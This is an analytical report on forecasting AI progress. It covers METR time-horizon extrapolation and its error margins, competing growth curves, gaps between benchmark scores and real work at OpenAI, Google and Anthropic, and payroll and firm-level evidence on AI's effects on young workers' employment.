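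Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and televisions, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made about 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks come in streaks, with one good year tending to follow another. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by allowing for streaks, but they chose the strength of that effect to fit those errors. Longer records gave better forecasts, and accuracy was still improving at 16 yearly changes, the longest record in their main comparison.

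The time horizon series began in 2019, so by the end of 2025 it had about six yearly changes. The table below applies the formula to a series of that length and to one with 30 yearly changes. It assumes K is 0.3 in natural logarithms, between Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors (0.24) and memory chips (0.38). Each entry is the factor by which a forecast would typically miss.

| Years ahead | Six yearly changes | Thirty yearly changes |
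|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.1 |

If the squared errors were twice as large, as in the hindcasts, the three-year figure for the short series would rise from 2.3 to 3.2. The true value of K for AI may also be higher than 0.3. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. The time horizon has improved faster than any technology in their data, including DNA sequencing, which had a K of 0.83.

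Testing more models doesn't lengthen the record. In this method, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so more results from the middle years don't change it. A forecaster who uses only models since 2023 has about three yearly changes, and the formula requires more than three. But if the pace of AI progress changed in 2023 or 2024, the older data come from a process that has ended. In the hindcasts, using the longer record worked better on average, because breaks in trend were not common enough to outweigh the benefit of more data.

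Those hindcasts probably understate how often trends end, though. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that had improved over their whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They dropped 13 others, including American nuclear power, whose cost rose.

Forecasters can extrapolate from what drives progress instead of from time. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law's errors were usually similar in direction and size to those of simple extrapolation over time, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

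### How published forecasts have fared

Several researchers have gone back and scored published forecasts. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because they defined success differently.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct if its error was within 30 percent of the forecast's length. For example, a 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 was correct if it happened between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Of the nine attributes examined, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while expert forecasts had the highest proportion of predicted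 events that had occurred.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts of at least ten years, on subjects such as population, energy and space technology. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those based on expert opinion. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. The success rate barely changed with distance, from 34 percent at ten years to 36 percent beyond 20.

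That last result doesn't show that long forecasts are as accurate as short ones, because the rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast but nine years in a thirty-year one. The comparison of methods also rests on few sources. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, and most of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban population and a NASA study of space technology. The NASA forecasts succeeded 68 percent of the time, while trend forecasts by the United Nations' food agency succeeded 20 percent of the time. Part of the apparent advantage of trends over experts may therefore reflect the subject or the people who made the forecasts.

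Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's work, concluded in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that little of value could be learned from such studies. It also found the random-guess comparisons in both studies unconvincing. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident.

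Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from 1990s publications, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate each from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies such as sensors and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

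These forecasters had an easier standard to meet. A prediction counted as true if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it appeared and whether or not any army adopted it. Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, and they acknowledge that this is a serious omission.

The high scores for information technology are encouraging for forecasts of AI capability, especially of whether a capability will arrive rather than exactly when. They offer much less support for forecasts of AI's effects on society. In Mullins's data, forecasts about the economy were the least successful, at 18 percent.

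### Cotra's 2026 forecast

Even a careful extrapolation can quickly look wrong. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's five hours, which the long-run trend would extend to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

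By March 5 Cotra had abandoned the forecast as much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months means doubling about every two months, much faster than any of METR's trends. But Cotra knew the measurement was poor, and she also relied on examples of agents completing well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess allowed for slower progress, since getting from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

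Press coverage of METR's November 2026 update put the time horizon of recent models at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That would be at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her revised guess. It is also close to the 41 hours that the 4.3-month doubling time implies for the end of the year. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is only a rough check on either forecast.

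### Which curve to extend

Exponential growth is itself an assumption. The same data may fit a curve that eventually levels off or one that grows ever faster.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. Such a curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest at its inflection point, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Their best fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Their curve had smaller errors in task length than METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they chose their curve to minimise those errors, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of task length.

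This simple S-curve failed almost at once. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models had horizons of less than two hours in mid-2025, so the ceiling would be under about four hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already passed that level in November 2025.

Ge and colleagues' more elaborate model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for its gains from training to reason at length. They estimated that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the second would pass its own in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. The levelling off has not appeared so far. Newsroom America relayed in November that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

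The idea behind the model could still be right even if its dates were wrong. Suppose progress depends on several technologies whose effects multiply, each following its own S-curve. While all of them are growing, their combined effect grows at the sum of their growth rates. When one flattens, its contribution to growth ends, but a new technology can replace it. Years of apparently steady exponential growth may then depend on breakthroughs continuing to arrive, and nobody could tell from the smooth trend that the next one will be late. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast that progress will plateau.

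Growth faster than exponential is just as hard to detect early. Suppose the horizon starts at five hours and first doubles in 4.3 months, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After 13 months the horizon is about 53 hours, compared with 41 if the doubling time stays constant. After 37 months it is more than two million hours, compared with 1,950. The formula gives an infinite horizon at 43 months, so actual growth must depart from it before then.

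For much of 2026, METR's tests could not have been used to distinguish a time horizon of 41 hours from one of 53. The Decoder reported that when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, the confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. Better measurement would help, but it could not show what will happen after the latest observation.

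A trend may also change from one shape to another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a process in which AI improves AI research. While people do all the research, progress is exponential. As AI shortens each round of improvement, progress becomes faster than exponential, then settles into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it slows as it approaches a ceiling, so the curve as a whole is an S-curve. A forecaster who finds the right curve for one phase could therefore be badly wrong about the next.

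### Reasons to expect the pace to slow or hold

Forecasters can't choose a curve from the data alone, so they have to argue about causes. One reason to expect a slowdown is the supply of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a model in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total research and development compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's doubling time doubles. If the time horizon is 41 hours at the end of 2026, lengthening the doubling time from 4.3 to 8.6 months would reduce the forecast for the end of 2028 from 1,950 hours to about 280.

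Better algorithms are not an independent way around a slowdown in compute, since finding them takes compute too. The model's weakness is that it assumes the relationship between compute and the time horizon stays fixed. Both grew steadily in the past, so there is little evidence of what happens when one of them slows.

Gains from new training methods might also run out. Ge and colleagues argue that technologies often improve fastest just after they are introduced, and companies began releasing reasoning models only in 2024. If those models caused a one-off jump, the 89-day doubling time since 2024 mostly reflects that jump, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. The continued gains in late 2026 are evidence against the faster growth ending early, but they don't show how long it can last.

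The main argument for expecting the recent pace to hold or increase is that AI now helps to develop AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had not expected such a large effect so soon.

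This is important evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company. Even if it is right, a one-time doubling of speed would produce a steeper exponential, and growth would remain faster than exponential only if AI's contribution kept increasing faster than the remaining research problems got harder.

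The measured trend could also change without any change in AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that task difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the logarithm of human completion time beyond about 30 hours. The horizon will rise sharply if month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, and stall if they are much more difficult.

It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR (2026) warned in January that reasonable people could extend its task suite in different ways and get quite different trends. For example, its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months require them to work with others. Nobody has yet decided which year-long tasks would count, so a forecast of 1,950 hours for the end of 2028 is uncertain in meaning as well as size.

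## Whether test results predict performance in real work

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would describe only how AI systems will perform on METR's tasks. A ministry that uses it to predict how they will perform on its own work has to assume that performance on METR's tasks and performance on that work are related in a stable way. Economists face a similar problem when they want to predict a policy's effects long before the results are available, and they have worked out when a substitute measurement is good enough.

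### When a proxy can replace an outcome

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) set out the conditions in *The Surrogate Index*. They had in mind programmes such as job training, whose effect on lifetime earnings takes decades to observe. Their method combines several short-term results into one index, the long-term outcome that those results predict. An experiment shows how the programme changes the short-term results. Older records, often of people who never took part, show how such results relate to the outcome. If S stands for a person's short-term results, X for background characteristics such as schooling, and Y for the outcome, then:

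index = average Y among people in the older records with the same S and X

effect on Y = average index with the programme − average index without it

In a test on a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

The method needs a sound experiment and two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the programme affects the outcome only through the short-term results, so once S and X are known, knowing whether a person took part doesn't help predict Y. Comparability means that the short-term results and the outcome are related in the same way in the older records as in the case being forecast.

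Suppose that with a ministry's earlier AI assistants, each 10-point rise in the score on a drafting test came with four extra cases closed per clerk per month. A new assistant scores 30 points higher, so the ministry expects 12 extra cases. Surrogacy fails if the assistant also affects the work in a way the test does not measure. For instance, its drafts may be so long that checking them takes up the time clerks needed for eight of those 12 cases. Comparability fails if the developer trained the new assistant on exercises that resemble the test. Its score would then have risen faster than its drafting ability, and each 10-point rise might bring only one extra case.

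Nobody can detect either failure by looking at the scores. It takes a measurement of the work itself.

### Controlled experiments

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) measured how AI affected programmers' speed in real work. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

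The models did well on coding benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure whether a program works. The programmers also spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and reading suggestions, more than half of which they rejected. This is the surrogacy problem, because AI changed the programmers' speed in ways that test scores don't measure. The trial was small and its participants knew their code unusually well, so it isn't good evidence about programmers in general.

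METR repeated the trial in late 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. Programmers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically significant. In its February report, METR (2026) considered the times hard to interpret because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This probably removed some of the largest gains from the data.

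*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group that illustrates the comparability problem. The researchers randomly gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, those with access completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated over 40 percent higher. On another business problem, consultants had to notice that interview notes changed the meaning of figures in a spreadsheet. About 84 percent of those without AI got it right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to. Although this problem looked to the consultants like the same sort of work, success on the shoe tasks poorly predicted success on it. But the researchers chose the problem because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment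 doesn't show how much consulting work was of that kind.

GPT-4 and the Claude models of early 2025 are far behind current systems, so neither experiment is evidence of what AI can't do now. More recent figures are mostly self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the version of the question. METR had expected a difference. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needed one.

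Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The survey and the repeated trial make it likely that AI now speeds up most technical work, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

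### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by testing AI agents on 240 completed freelance projects that somebody paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 29 hours per project and a median of 11.5. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

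In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to results Anthropic released with the model. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

The index is much closer to an economic outcome than a set of exam questions is, and no program scores it. But a score of 41 percent doesn't mean that AI could take over 41 percent of freelance work, because the index leaves out projects in which the freelancer has to keep consulting the client, and a client who used Fable 5.2 for everything would have to find out which results were bad.

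The index also allows a rough check on time horizons. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that the curve relating success rate to task length has a slope (β) of about 0.6. If GPT-5's curve had the same slope, its horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would imply success on about 27 percent of tasks as long as the median project, but it completed only 1.7 percent of the projects. With the same slope, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly 40 hours would imply 68 percent, but it completed 21 percent.

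Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks involve little drawing or animation, but the size of the gap also changed. The success rate predicted from the time horizon was 16 times the actual rate for GPT-5 and about three times the actual rate for Astra. A forecaster who had measured the gap in 2025 and applied the same correction a year later would have expected Astra to complete about 4 percent of the projects. Benchmarks can therefore lead forecasters to predict too much, or too little if they correct for a gap that has since narrowed.

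### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe AI doing real work earlier than anyone else, since their researchers use it all day. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its own use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main results. Of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

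The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single overall score would not show that difference. Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of them in a day.

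Two months earlier, in another report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still fail at most four-to-eight-hour tasks, because systems can sometimes succeed at a task long before they do so reliably.

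OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give its agents, and people hand over harder tasks as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same pattern among customers using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. If the tasks within each band also became harder, OpenAI's success rates understate how much its agents improved.

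Google's conclusions were more cautious. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. The two companies' findings are consistent, because faster coding doesn't speed up a project that is waiting for an experiment to finish. OpenAI also expected its overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

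### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that benchmarks badly mislead forecasters. He worked out each company's internal horizon, the task length at which its agents succeed 80 percent of the time on internal work. He then estimated METR's horizon for models with the same scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When he compared the internal horizons with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios were 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

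Naam also gives larger ratios, of 133 and 177, by comparing internal work with the estimated 26.7-hour horizon of the most advanced models in September. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare models of similar measured ability, but even these aren't like-for-like comparisons.

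One difference is that METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's may be for researchers who already know it. For its original time-horizon paper, METR compared the two groups on a few tasks from its own software, and outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that counts as 20 minutes at OpenAI might therefore count as several hours in METR's suite, and this alone could account for much of a 33-fold gap.

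The definitions of success also differ. METR's programs check whether the result passes, while OpenAI counts whether the agent finished without human intervention. A researcher may intervene after a change of mind, or to save an hour with a hint, even if the agent could have finished alone. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not reliably check an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours.

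Choosing 80 percent success also makes a large difference. The last two rows of this table come from a rough calculation that fits METR's type of curve to the OpenAI rates. It treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two bands.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
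| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80 percent horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. At 50 percent success, the internal horizon is about 2.2 hours. Recent models have a horizon of roughly 40 hours on METR's tasks, about 18 times as long, although the two figures may not come from the same models. Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not justify handing over a week of work.

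His other main claim, that real progress is much slower than forecast, has less support. He points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predict. In the table, the 80 percent horizon also hardly moves from March. But the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months. That is slightly slower than METR's 4.3-month doubling time for models since 2023 and faster than its long-run figure of seven months.

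The 80 percent figures in the table are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 15 percent instead of 13, the implied 80 percent horizon would have been under six minutes that month and would have nearly tripled by October.

Naam's critics have raised the possibility that some internal tasks are impossible. Suppose agents could never finish one in five of OpenAI's tasks alone, whatever their length, perhaps because they lacked access to a system. Their success rate could then never exceed 80 percent. Removing those tasks from the October data would raise the implied 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The failures would still matter because, unlike most benchmarks, real work contains such obstacles. But part of the gap would reflect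 how companies organise work, which they can change without better models.

Critics also object that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Naam replies that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. The public instead has an assessment by METR.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. They estimated that Anthropic had progressed roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

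The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

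The shape of the change is also open to dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. A jump from a larger model would raise the average for the year but wouldn't continue, so a forecaster who extrapolated the full doubling would overestimate future progress.

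METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Some news coverage left this out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification matters because Anthropic's index is made from benchmarks, and if benchmark gains only partly carry over into real work, the pace of useful progress may have risen by less than the index did.

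Anthropic told METR that it had redacted most of the stronger evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Such small differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already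 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If methods normally provide half to two-thirds of progress and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 to three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this range to two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights labour and computing power equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

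Cotra notes that this is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain. Those reports are weak support, because people have badly misjudged such gains before. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its first Mythos model, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered AI very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

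Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded from several economic models that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

If AI exactly doubled the researchers' speed, which is Kwa's minimum, Cotra's formula implies that methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecast Mowshowitz cites, had expected about that rate of overall progress for 2026. The rate is also within the range of METR's alternative analyses, though below its main confidence interval. A large, real gain in researchers' output is therefore compatible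 with a modest acceleration of AI progress, and code counts cannot show whether Anthropic's pace has doubled.

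## Early signs in economic and social data

If AI is changing the economy beyond the companies that build it, the change should eventually appear in payrolls, tax records and job advertisements. Economists have searched these records for AI's effects since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found a clear change in the employment of young office workers, but they disagree about how much of it AI caused.

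### Ranking occupations by exposure

Payroll records don't show whether AI did part of someone's job, so researchers begin by estimating how exposed each occupation is to AI. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who rated the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without any loss of quality. Tasks for which the model would need additional software counted half. In simplified form:

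exposure = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks exposed only with added software) / all tasks

An occupation with ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed and two need added software, scores 0.5. Researchers then sort occupations into five groups by score and compare how employment or wages in each group have changed since late 2022. They use the less exposed groups to estimate what would have happened without AI.

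Exposure scores are an imperfect guide to AI's effect on jobs. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs that require a degree and that people can do from home, so anything else that hurts such jobs can look like an effect of AI. The scores also reflect what a model could do rather than what employers use it for.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied this method to records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. In the first version, published in August 2025, they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. In the August 2026 version, which uses data up to June, the headline figure is 19 percent.

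The two figures measure different things. The 13 percent came from a statistical model that adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm, while the 19 percent is a simpler comparison between groups of occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed groups was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in about a year, rather than the six points that separate 13 and 19.

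Several details point towards AI. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The young workers' shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs, as one would expect if firms were giving AI the routine work they used to give beginners. The shortfall is also largest where people use AI to replace labour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to job tasks and separates those in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. Where using Claude to do the task was one standard deviation more common, employment of the youngest workers fell by about ten percentage points more. Using Claude to help a person do the task had no such link with falling employment.

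Adjusting for education makes the result much less certain. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves this to nine points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to eight points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

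The more and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Iscenko and Millet (2026) said the diagnosis that AI is behind the fall is flawed. In reply to another common objection, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argued that higher interest rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which supports this argument. However, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that, with improved data processing, estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13 percent did, now depend more on the choice of statistical model.

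Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, that figure could overstate the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed, because the gap also widens when young people take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 young people then make that switch. Exposed occupations now employ 950 and less exposed ones 1,050, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, while employment in every older age group grew.

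### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

If AI is the cause, the fall in young people's employment should be steeper at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to monthly government records and compared how earnings and hours had changed since before ChatGPT for adopters and similar non-adopters. For example, if adopters' earnings rose by 6 percent and non-adopters' by 5, the estimated effect would be 1 percent.

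The estimated average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall, because if AI adoption were the cause, employment would probably have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged it.

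The Danish records end in December 2024, though, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few had agents that could carry out a task from start to finish. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss some effects. An advertising agency that never uses AI may hire fewer juniors because its clients now write their own copy with a chatbot. Another employer may leave posts unfilled because it expects AI to do the work soon.

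American evidence points the other way. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the résumés of tens of millions of workers at more than 280,000 firms, counting a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to build generative AI into its operations. They found that junior employment dropped sharply at adopters relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired more slowly, while senior employment barely changed. The two studies may disagree partly because they define adoption differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot takes little effort, whereas a firm that recruits specialists to integrate AI has probably decided to change how it works. But such firms may also have been planning to hire fewer juniors for other reasons, which is difficult to rule out from résumés.

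Broader measures have changed less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found the US mix of occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, to be broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

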